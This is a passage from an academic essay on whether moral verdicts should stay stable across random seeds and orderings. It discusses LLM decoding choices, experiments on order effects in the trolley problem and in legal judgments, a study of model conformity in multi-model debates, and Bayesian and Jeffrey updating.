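When only the random seed changes, we could require every run to reach the same verdict, or only the distribution of verdicts to stay the same. Any model would meet the weaker requirement, apart from sampling error, because a new batch of seeds samples the same distribution as the old one. Even a model that decided every question by coin toss would pass. Only the stricter requirement can therefore detect a problem, but it needs to be justified.

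The evidence view gives a reason for a model to reach the same verdict in every run. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the daughter should keep quiet. A model that always answers "keep quiet" is right 90% of the time, while one that gives that answer in a random 90% of runs is right only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Uncertainty doesn't justify varying the verdict, since the model can give the likelier answer every time and state how confident it is.

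The strict demand is harder to defend on the other two views. If the runs split 60–40 and none rests on a misunderstanding of the options, reporting a single verdict would leave out the split.

All three can agree that a verdict should vary less when the considerations clearly favour one side. People's verdicts seem to follow this pattern to some extent. They wavered more over the harder kidney choices and reversed least often about the murderous surgeon.

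### Ties and hard choices

If the reasons for telling the brother and for keeping quiet balance exactly, neither verdict is a mistake, and picking one at random seems harmless. The evidence view's lower bound on error, half the flip rate, then doesn't apply, because it holds only if one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong.

Exact ties are probably rare. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, in which case reason may permit either. Ruth Chang, in her 2002 paper "The Possibility of Parity", argues that they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In later work she holds that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason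 for one option by committing herself to it. A random seed cannot make that commitment for the daughter. If Chang is right, every run of the procedure should report that the options are on a par and leave the choice to the daughter.

An experimenter could try to tell a tie from parity by adding a small consideration. Suppose the brother has already booked a visit for next month, which slightly weakens the case for telling him now. If the two options were exactly tied, every run should now choose "keep quiet", but if they were on a par, the runs may stay split. A merely noisy model may also stay split, so the split alone cannot establish parity.

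Repeated random picking can also lead a person to act inconsistently. If the daughter uses the procedure again each day, she could promise her father on Monday that she will stay silent and break the promise on Tuesday, which may be worse than making either choice once. Someone who breaks a tie at random should therefore do it only once and keep to the result.

When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, choosing between them by lottery gives each a fair chance. Every run can reach the verdict "hold a lottery," and the patients can watch the draw. If a hidden seed determines which patient a run chooses instead, it looks as if someone judged that patient's claim to be stronger.

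### Passing the test emptily

The easiest way to pass the strict test is to fix the seed. If the software is also controlled, every rerun gives the same text, although another seed might have given the opposite verdict. Setting the temperature to zero has much the same effect, because the model then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), even if it leads by only 50.1% to 49.9%. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically breaks an exact tie by taking the token with the lowest index, or number in the vocabulary list. If "keep" and "tell" are tied and "keep" comes first in the list, the model will advise silence every time only because of that order. Robustness scores can be uninformative for the same reason. In work on personas, Costa and colleagues found that measured robustness grows without limit as the temperature falls.

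Greedy decoding may not return the model's most common verdict. For example, 40% of runs might open with the father's trust and always end in "keep quiet", while 35% open with the brother and 25% with the family as a whole, and all of these end in "tell him". Greedy decoding would choose the most likely opening and end in "keep quiet", though 60% of sampled runs end in "tell him".

Majority voting hides the variation between runs without removing it. If single runs split 60–40, two of them disagree 48% of the time. Two majority votes of 101 runs each disagree only about 4% of the time, even though single runs still split 60–40. On the evidence view, voting can improve accuracy if each run is more likely right than wrong and their errors are independent. Even then, researchers should report the split alongside the majority answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend something similar for maths problems,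 which is to sample many runs and report the average with error bars. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and opposes deterministic inference in its title.

Fixing the seed can also spoil the other experiments. Reruns of the original question always give the same answer, so the measured noise floor is zero. But once the wording changes, the model uses the same random numbers with different probabilities and soon produces a different text. In the 90% example, the experimenter could still record a flip rate near 18%, and with a noise floor of zero she would attribute all of it to the wording.

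## Changing the order of cases and speakers: what experiments found

In the running example, the daughter hears both considerations before she decides, and only their order changes. Most experiments on order change something else, and researchers use the phrase "order effect" for at least three different manipulations:

- Case order: people judge two complete dilemmas in a row, and the experimenter swaps the dilemmas.
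- Consideration order: people judge one dilemma, and the experimenter rearranges the reasons or evidence inside it.
- Speaker or option order: the experimenter changes who talks first in a debate, or which of two answers appears first on the page.

In the notation $E = F(v, f, o, w, r)$, $o$ refers only to the order of considerations. Swapping cases also changes what someone has just thought about, because a person who judges a dilemma second has already considered another one. Swapping speakers changes which arguments a deliberator encounters before committing to a verdict.

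### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

The best-known experiments on case order tested professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers who had a master's degree or doctorate in the subject to academics from other fields and to non-academics. Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, gave an interim count of about 280 philosophers.

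Participants rated each case on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. In one kind of pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by shoving a person into its path. A second kind of pair involved moral luck, for example a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. The remaining pairs compared an action with an omission, for example snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

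Schwitzgebel and Cushman then counted how many people gave both cases in a pair the same rating. For Push and Switch the shares were:

| Group | Push first | Switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 73% | 54% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 75% | 50% |
| Other academics | 71% | 55% |
| Non-academics | 68% | 53% |

The order of the cases mostly changes judgments of Switch. People tend to condemn pushing whether they see Push first or second. Those who have just condemned it often condemn flipping the switch too, while those who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch. The other kinds of pair produced shifts of similar size, and order affected the philosophers no less than anyone else.

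Each participant saw only one order, so the data don't show which participants would have answered differently in the other. But sampling error aside, a gap of 19 points means that at least 19% of the philosophers would have changed their answer about whether the cases are equivalent, and the true figure is higher if some would have moved the opposite way. The design also avoids the noise-floor problem, because people whose answers waver from week to week should be equally common in both groups.

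### From cases to principles

The questionnaire ended with a more abstract question, about the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that using someone's death as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the death as a side effect, and philosophers often cite it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap grew to 70% against 28% when the order of the moral luck pair affected answers in the same direction. Among philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

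By then everyone had read the same cases. Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases shaped the verdicts, and that many philosophers then picked a principle to fit the verdicts they had already given.

The evidence for this is less consistent than the 28% figure suggests. Order also affected whether philosophers endorsed a principle about moral luck, but not whether they endorsed one about actions and omissions. The pattern was reversed among non-philosophers. The widest gap came from an effect Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted, in which the order of the moral luck cases changed views on double effect.

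Rini raises a different doubt in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years can remember what she thinks about it instead of forming a new intuition, and the order of two cases in a survey shouldn't affect what she remembers. If order did change the answers, Rini suspects that the experiment recorded fleeting or uncertain reactions rather than what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable over time. The results would then do little to undermine the work of philosophers who build theories only on considered judgments.

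### Expertise, stable opinions and a forced delay

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) designed a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, partly to meet this objection. They looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the boxcar. In Drop there is no physical contact, but the victim's death is still used as a means.

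Half the participants received instructions to think of arguments for and against their first reaction, and to consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before the question appeared. Since most philosophers would recognize a trolley problem at once, this gave them a good chance to guess what was coming and prepare a consistent answer.

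The average ratings, where higher numbers mean morally worse, were:

| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Changing the order again affected ratings of Switch the most. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did. For Drop and Switch, it was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

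The delay for reflection led more people to distinguish the two cases, whichever they saw first. Median time on the opening case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, and 39% of those told to reflect rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the delay made people less sensitive to order, though their sample was large enough that they would probably have detected even a fairly small reduction.

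Order affected specialists in ethics at least as much as other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share rating the two cases the same rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The difference between these shifts could be due to chance, especially since it was one of many such comparisons. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect before the experiment, and order affected them at least as much as it did the rest. This weakens Rini's explanation but doesn't refute it, because few professionals like to describe their own opinions as unstable, so these reports may be unreliable.

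The effect on principles did not reappear. Philosophers endorsed double effect at nearly the same rate whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). But only 66 of them were in conditions close to those of the original experiment, too few to show whether the earlier result was a fluke. The new questionnaire also differed in having no moral luck cases and in asking about other dilemmas just before the principles. So there is fairly strong evidence that case order changes philosophers' verdicts, but only one study has found that it changes which principles they endorse.

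Order might also affect theories, which take longer to form than answers to a questionnaire. Schwitzgebel mentions that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem to see whether authors' conclusions were related to the order in which they presented the cases, and saw no strong relationship. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's account, the philosopher Mike Otsuka wonders about the effect of the order in which the whole profession met its examples. In one variant, the sidetrack loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five if it did not hit the one. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley there, but they met this variant after the ordinary trolley case. Otsuka gave undergraduates in a lecture a bridge case and then a looping bridge case before they had seen the ordinary version. In a show of hands, most of those who gave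 an opinion said it was wrong to turn the trolley. This is weak evidence, but what he describes is closer to long reflection than anything in the surveys.

### The same deaths in other words

The 2015 questionnaire also varied wording, using a type of problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A will certainly save 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. The other version describes the same consequences by the number of people who will die. A parallel problem involved a nuclear meltdown that threatened 600 people. Each participant answered one problem in each wording.

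On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. This framing effect was much larger than the effect of case order on the trolley ratings, and neither the forced delay nor self-reported expertise in framing effects reduced it.

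Order also mattered here, as both groups' choices were closer to an even split on the second problem. Wording therefore had less influence on people who had just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against a charitable explanation from the psychologist David Mandel, who argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program look better in that version. If this fully explained the effect, wording should have influenced choices on the second problem as much as on the first.

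### Judges and jurors

Case order matters especially in courts because they tend to follow earlier decisions, so a verdict that depends partly on which case came first can govern later cases. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) ran five studies with a total of 1,023 participants, overwhelmingly laypeople, using pairs of life-or-death legal cases in both orders.

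In one study, 199 British participants acted as the judge in two cases. In each, a hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can go to two people who will otherwise die, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this would be lawful. The patient has multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% of participants granted the application, compared with 39% when it came after the depression case. Its average acceptability rating fell from 57.9 to 43.4 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 0.43 standard deviations. The depression case's rating fell less, from 32.8 to 27.2, which could be chance, though the share who granted that application fell from 21% to 9%.

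Another study asked 210 people to act as jurors in scenarios based on an English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. In the "captain" version, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. The accused argue duress of circumstances, meaning they broke the law to avoid death or serious injury. In the apprentice case, jurors rated the reasonableness of this defence at 51.5 out of 100 when they judged that case first and 36.2 when they judged it after the captain case, a drop of 0.51 standard deviations. Guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 82%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The rating for the captain case again changed less, from 69.3 to 64.4.

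Verdicts on the multiple sclerosis case moved towards the verdict on the depression case, as they would if people wanted to be consistent with what they had just decided. But that would not explain why verdicts on the apprentice case moved away from the more lenient verdict on the captain. Perhaps a fair lottery makes people notice that nobody asked the apprentice. Troop and Lagnado tried to produce the same shifts by making the relevant information more prominent in other ways, but failed, so this explanation is in doubt too.

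Another possible explanation is that people simply become stricter as they go along. In these two studies, all four cases got a lower average rating in second place than in first, though only two of the drops were clearly more than chance. Putting an unrelated case first would help separate any such trend from the influence of the particular case that came before.

Troop and Lagnado distinguish their experiments from older research on the order of evidence within a single trial (consideration order). Most of those studies found that later evidence weighs more, a few found the reverse, and Pennington and Hastie found evidence more persuasive when it followed the order of the story than when it came in random order. Decision-makers in a trial do hear everything before they decide, but the evidence mostly concerns what happened. The daughter already knows what happened and has to decide what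 it gives her reason to do.

### Who speaks first

For language models, the closest experiment is the part of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 2025 debate study in which the models took turns. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet debated the Reddit dilemmas, and each speaker saw the verdicts and explanations others had already given in that round.

When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round. With the order swapped, about 40% did. When the two answered at the same time, without seeing each other's verdicts, 66% did. So GPT-4.1 was more likely to agree after reading Claude's answer, while Claude was, if anything, less likely to agree after reading GPT-4.1's. Gemini resembled GPT-4.1. When it spoke second to either of the other models, roughly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round.

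To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. In simplified form, the score of a possible verdict $v$ is

$$s(v) = \text{baseline}(v) + \alpha \cdot \text{own}(v) + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\, n_{\text{prev}}(v) + \gamma_{\text{within}}\, n_{\text{within}}(v)$$

where $\text{own}(v)$ is 1 if the speaker gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and the two counts record how often the verdict has come up in earlier rounds and earlier in the current round. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The baseline depends on the speaker and the dilemma. Expressed as odds ratios, the estimates were:

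| Speaker | Repeating its own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |

If GPT-4.1 is equally likely to give either of two verdicts, seeing one other speaker choose the first raises its probability of choosing that verdict to about 90% (odds of 9.2 to 1). The figure is 84% for Gemini and about 51% for Claude. In a further set of debates, another speaker's verdict in the same round roughly halved the odds that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 would give the same verdict (an estimated odds ratio of about 0.5).

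Of the three models, GPT-4.1 was the least likely to change its verdict after giving one, but the most easily swayed by the others' verdicts before it had given its own. Having the models answer only simultaneously would have revealed just the first of these tendencies. With three speakers, the effect of an opening verdict also depended on who spoke next. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, more than 70% of the debates ended by clearing the person who had posted the dilemma, but this lean disappeared when Claude went second.

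Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, so a change in any single dilemma could be noise, but noise could hardly explain a gap of 50 points across 1,000 dilemmas. Newer models have replaced all three main models, and the estimates vary so much between models of similar age that they are a poor guide to how current systems would behave.

### Running both orders and averaging

Experimenters who are interested in something other than order usually treat it as a nuisance. They run every comparison in both orders and average the results, a practice called counterbalancing. Suppose a model advises the daughter to keep quiet in 90% of runs when her father's confidence comes first and in 30% when it comes second. Writing the two shares as

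$$p_1 = m + b, \qquad p_2 = m - b$$

gives an average $m$ of 60% and an order effect $b$ of 30 points. Another model might give the same advice in 60% of runs in either order. After averaging, the two look identical.

That is harmless when comparing the models' overall leanings, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know what values a model has. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles, among them loyalty, sanctity and avoiding emotional harm. A model that weighs such principles consistently should make transitive choices, so if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. The researchers repeated the comparisons at six levels of severity and printed each pair in both orders to test the effect of option order.

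Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking was possible, in 26 of 30 sets of comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking almost reversed. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity levels, the rankings for four of the five models were tidy and nearly identical. They also agreed with most people's rankings about which wrongs come first and last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets.

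It may seem odd that an average could create a ranking that was never there. An invented example with three wrongs shows how it happens. The figures are the probability that a model picks the first-named wrong as worse:

| Comparison | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal or desecration | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harm or desecration | 40% | 90% | 65% |

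In the original order, the model's choices are circular. It judges harm worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than desecration, and desecration worse than harm. In the reversed order, it judges betrayal worst, then harm, then desecration. In the averages, harm ranks worst, then betrayal, then desecration, a ranking the model did not produce in either order.

Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity as well as order, so option order accounts for only part of their result. They also read each choice from the probabilities of the answer's first token, before the model had reasoned, and a model that deliberated first might choose more consistently. Psychologists usually give different orders to different people, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, so they can measure the shift only across groups. With a model, an experimenter can run every case in both orders, starting fresh each time, and report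 $b$ alongside $m$.

### Hearing everything before deciding

None of these experiments presents a full set of moral reasons in different orders and asks for a verdict only at the end. The trolley and court studies collected a verdict after each case, when one group had read something the other had not. In the debates that ended after one round, the opening speaker never had to respond to anyone else's argument. Wasson and colleagues showed both options before asking, but two short descriptions are hardly a full set of reasons. The 2012 question about double effect comes closest, since every philosopher had read all the cases by then, but its result did not reappear in 2015.

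The missing experiment on the daughter's case would start with a long list of considerations, such as the confidence, the brother's wish to visit, how he took bad news in the past, and what the father fears. Each run would shuffle the list, present every item, and ask for a verdict only after the last one. An idealization procedure that lets people keep learning until nothing is left to learn would be more like this experiment than like a survey involving two boxcars.

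## When the order of reasons may rightly matter

Suppose someone ran that experiment and the daughter's verdict still depended on the order of the list, even though she had heard every item before answering. The usual argument that something has gone wrong comes from probability theory, as does the best-known counterexample.

### Why order drops out under Bayes' rule

The evidence view allows us to treat "the daughter should tell her brother" as a hypothesis that is either true or false. Let her start undecided, with odds of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, tells her to multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Say the brother's wish to visit has a ratio of 3 and the father's confidence a ratio of 1/2. Then

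$$1 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \;=\; 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \;=\; 1.5$$

In either order she finishes at odds of 1.5, a probability of 60%, though halfway through she is at 75% in one order and 33% in the other.

The order can still affect how much each item moves the daughter. Suppose her aunt and uncle both say that her brother copes well with bad news, but the uncle is only repeating the aunt. Whichever of them speaks first changes her odds, and the other adds nothing. An experimenter who measured her odds after each conversation would find that the aunt had an effect only when she spoke first, although the final odds were the same in both orders.

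"Order" can also mean either the order in which things happened or the order in which she learned of them, and the difference matters. A father who asks for secrecy and later allows disclosure has left different instructions from one who allows disclosure and later asks for secrecy. The facts $f$ differ between the two cases, however she learns of them. Phillips and Hahn, in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, study a less obvious example, hearsay that passes through two witnesses of unequal reliability.

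Suppose the aunt always passes on any news she has but, when she has none, invents some half the time. The uncle never invents anything but forgets half of what he learns. If the aunt is the original witness and the uncle reports her story, the report has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they swap places, the ratio is 1.5. The two chains are different evidence, so Bayes' rule permits different conclusions.

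In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner states the general principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable to believe on the basis of it. She argues that a popular view of disagreement violates this principle. On that view, a person should move towards the opinion of an equally well-placed person who disagrees with them. Suppose the daughter is 80% confident that she should tell her brother, and she moves halfway towards the opinion of each friend she consults. If the first friend is at 20% and the second at 60%, she goes to 50% and then 55%. If she meets them in the reverse order, she goes to 70% and then 45%. The results differ because the last friend's opinion gets half the weight. If she instead remembers all three opinions and averages them equally, she gets 53% in either order.

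### Evidence that leaves some doubt

Bayes' rule in its simplest form assumes that the daughter becomes certain of each piece of evidence. Often she doesn't. Let E be the claim that her brother already suspects something, and F the claim that their father has told other relatives. The two tend to go together, so she starts with these probabilities:

- both true: 0.4
- E only: 0.1
- F only: 0.1
- neither: 0.4

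An oddly worded message from her brother then leaves her 80% sure of E. No sentence describes exactly what she learned from it, so she has nothing definite to feed into Bayes' rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. She sets the new probability of E directly and leaves alone every probability that is conditional on E or on its falsehood, a requirement known as rigidity. For any other claim A,

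$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{new}}(E)\,P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E) + P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }E)\,P_{\text{old}}(A \mid \text{not }E)$$

She rescales the probabilities of the cases where E is true so that they add up to 0.8, and the rest so that they add up to 0.2. Later she talks to her aunt, who seems to know nothing, and sets the probability of F to 0.3 in the same way. The table shows both orders.

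| Step | Both | E only | F only | Neither | P(E) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set P(E) to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Then set P(F) to 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| *Start again* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set P(F) to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Then set P(E) to 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

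In one order she ends up 63% sure that her brother suspects something, and in the other 80% sure. Because E and F are linked, the later step partly undoes the earlier one. If both inputs concerned the same claim, the later one would completely undo the earlier one. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the later evidence in such conflicts as "overwriting" the earlier evidence.

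Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replies that reversing the inputs doesn't reverse the experiences, even though the order of evidence seems to change what a person should believe here. In the upper half of the table, the daughter is 68% sure of F when she meets her aunt, so to bring her to 0.3 the conversation has to cut the odds on F to about a fifth of what they were. In the lower half she is only 50% sure, so a much milder conversation, which cuts the odds to about 43%, is enough. The aunt must therefore have behaved differently in the two cases. The brother's message differs too, since it multiplies the odds on E by 4 in one order and by about 6.5 in the other.

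The fix is to update on what each experience contributes rather than on the probability she holds after it. Suppose the message has a weight of 4 and the conversation a weight of about 0.2, and each multiplies the odds by its weight. If the conversation comes first, the probability of F falls to 0.17 and that of E to 0.30. The message then raises the probability of E to 0.63, the same as in the other order.

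The new probability of a claim reflects what a person knew beforehand as well as what she has just learned, so two people can reach the same probability without having learned the same thing. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces this idea to letters that Rudolf Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, and calls the contrary assumption "profoundly mistaken". Hartry Field worked out a version of the repair in 1978, and Wagner sets out the proof that equal weights guarantee the same result in either order.

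Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field had tied the weight to the stimulus. If one look at the message multiplies the odds on E by 4, three looks multiply them by 64, and the daughter could make herself 98% sure by rereading it. Wagner answers by having the weight stand for what she learns, so a second look at the same words can have a weight of 1. An argument repeated in a debate should work the same way, and counting it afresh each time would be a mistake whatever order the arguments come in.

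### When later news changes what earlier news was worth

If each experience has a fixed weight, the order of experiences stops mattering. Jonathan Weisberg argued in his 2009 paper "Commutativity or Holism?" that this repair gives up holism, the view that how far an experience supports a belief depends on what else the person believes.

In an invented example, a daughter phones her father and his voice shakes. It would shake if he were afraid or had a cold, and not otherwise. Before the call, she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is afraid and, independently, a 10% chance that he has a cold. The shaking should make her about 91% sure that he is afraid. If she then learns that he has a cold, she should go back to 50%, because the cold explains the shaking whether or not he is afraid.

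If she applies Jeffrey's rule to "afraid" and "not afraid", rigidity keeps the cold independent of the fear, so learning about the cold leaves her at 91% instead of returning her to 50%. If she had known about the cold before she phoned, she would sensibly have given the shaking no weight and stayed at 50%. She can make the two orders agree by always giving a shaky voice a weight of 10, but then she is 91% sure in both, which is silly.

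Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a set of alternatives for which rigidity plainly fails. This fits the phone call, because if the father isn't afraid, the shaking raises the chance of a cold from 10% to certainty, which changes the conditional probabilities. The daughter should work with all four combinations of fear and cold. The shaking rules out "neither", the cold then rules out "afraid but no cold", and the probability that he is afraid returns to 50%, whichever she learns first.

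Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a real problem. Others would change the rule. J. Dmitri Gallow proposes a "holistic" rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory, though *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* argues that it is just a special case of Jeffrey's. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, would drop rigidity when someone learns that a claim is true and, in doing so, learns how it is true.

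On any of these accounts, an idealization procedure must let late news change the weight of something the deliberator has already counted. A procedure that keeps only a running total can't do this, because by the time the daughter hears about the cold, it has only the figure of 91% and no record of how much the shaky voice contributed to it.

### Verdicts along the way and verdicts at the end

Experiments on moral judgment rarely come with likelihood ratios, but their designers face a related question about when to ask for a verdict. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two things that psychologists call order effects. An updating effect appears in judgments people give partway through, when one group has seen something the other hasn't. A genuine ordering effect appears in judgments people give after seeing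 everything.

They use the distinction against philosophers who infer from order effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. If the argument is about updating effects, there is plenty of evidence for them, but the argument's principle is false, because people may learn something from one case that bears on the next. If it is about genuine ordering effects, there is little evidence for them. They add that the principle would then also imply that memory, testimony, perception and deliberation are unreliable, since all of these are sensitive to order in the same sense.

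Horne and Livengood seem right that an updating effect is not by itself a reason to think judgments unreliable, though they don't claim that judgments showing the effect are reliable. Whether the effect is innocent depends on whether people learned something from the earlier case. Undergraduates may learn something from their first trolley problem, but philosophers who have taught the problem for years probably learn very little from reading it again in a survey, so calling the shifts in their judgments "updating" doesn't excuse them.

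Learning should also last longer than the effect of something being briefly prominent. Horne, Powell and Hummel tested this in their 2015 paper "A Single Counterexample Leads to Stable Moral Belief Updating". They had people rate a moral belief along with other controversial beliefs, then read a set of dilemmas that included one about killing a patient for his organs. The scale had labels only at its ends, which made it hard to recall an earlier rating and adjust it. They found that the change in belief was stable. We would expect this if the dilemma had given people a reason, though a lasting change can also have bad causes.

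The charge about memory and perception is weaker. It works against the principle that any judgment influenced by order is unreliable, since people recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and nobody concludes that memory is worthless. But a critic of intuitions can instead hold that a judgment loses credibility in proportion to how often order decides it. Memory does fairly well by that standard. Order mostly affects which items a person recalls, and she can check a doubtful item against the list, which she can't do with a moral verdict.

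On the principle of degree, the size of the effect is what matters. Among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, the 19-point gap between the two orders implies an error rate of at least about 10% on the evidence view, well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. But moral arguments often rely on several such judgments. If each of five has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. So order effects of this size give philosophers much more reason to distrust long arguments from cases than to distrust a single clear verdict.

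### Carrying a verdict to the next case

People might also judge a later case differently because they are trying to be consistent. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell call this consistency reasoning and make it central to their account of moral progress in *A Better Ape* (2022). A person notices that she has reacted differently to two cases that she considers alike in every morally relevant respect. She then either lives with the inconsistency or revises the reaction that is harder to defend.

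Kumar and Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people carry a verdict from one case to another when they see no relevant difference between the two. On their reading, people who condemn Switch after Push are doing this, so an order effect could even be to those people's credit.

Rehren and Blunden (2024) object in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that none of the experiments Kumar and Campbell cite set out to test consistency reasoning, and that psychologists have proposed other explanations and have evidence for them. One explanation is that a dilemma makes part of a causal structure stand out, and people then see the next dilemma in the same way. Experiments by Hannikainen and Wiegmann mostly support this account. They found order effects even in dilemmas with little emotional force and in judgments about whether an act broke a rule. But the effect disappeared or became symmetrical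 when the act sacrificed objects instead of people.

Rehren and Blunden also point out that the evidence comes from trolley cases, which may have little to do with how people came to reject slavery. They consider the effects too small as well. In the 2012 study, seeing Push first moved the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas moral progress often means rejecting what one used to accept.

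The objection about size is the least persuasive of these. An average shift of half a point could come from everyone moving slightly, or from one person in eight moving four points, which is a reversal. The 2015 follow-up also found a larger shift, a full point for Switch. The lack of direct evidence is more serious, since an experimenter who sees only the ratings can't distinguish consistency reasoning from its rivals.

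Even if Kumar and Campbell are right about the psychology, consistency reasoning doesn't justify a final verdict that depends on order. Suppose the daughter is very sure that pushing is wrong and only fairly sure that flipping the switch is fine, and then decides that the cases are alike. Her approval of flipping the switch is then harder to defend than her disapproval of pushing, whichever case she read first. If she read Switch first, she should go back and change her answer. The surveys recorded that answer before she read Push, so they couldn't show whether she later changed it.

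It is therefore reasonable to let the verdict on one case guide the next, as long as the later verdict can also lead someone to revise the earlier one. Giving the earlier verdict extra weight because it came first needs a separate defence, which is sometimes available. If the daughter told her brother at once when their mother fell ill last year, he may now fairly expect the same. But that reason concerns how she has treated him, and she could learn of his expectation at any point in her deliberation.

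### Updating on a deck of cards

Researchers can more easily measure how well people keep order from affecting their conclusions when the right answer is known. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had people guess which of two decks a series of cards came from. Deck A was mostly blue and Deck B mostly orange. A wheel spin selected one deck, and participants then saw four cards drawn from it one at a time, with each card returned before the next draw. After each card, they reported how likely it was that the cards came from Deck A.

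In one version, six of Deck A's ten cards were blue and six of Deck B's ten were orange. Each blue card multiplies the odds on Deck A by 1.5, and each orange card divides them by 1.5. Three blue cards and one orange card give odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%, regardless of when the orange card is drawn. Participants' reports averaged almost exactly 69%, but they were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last than when it came second or third.

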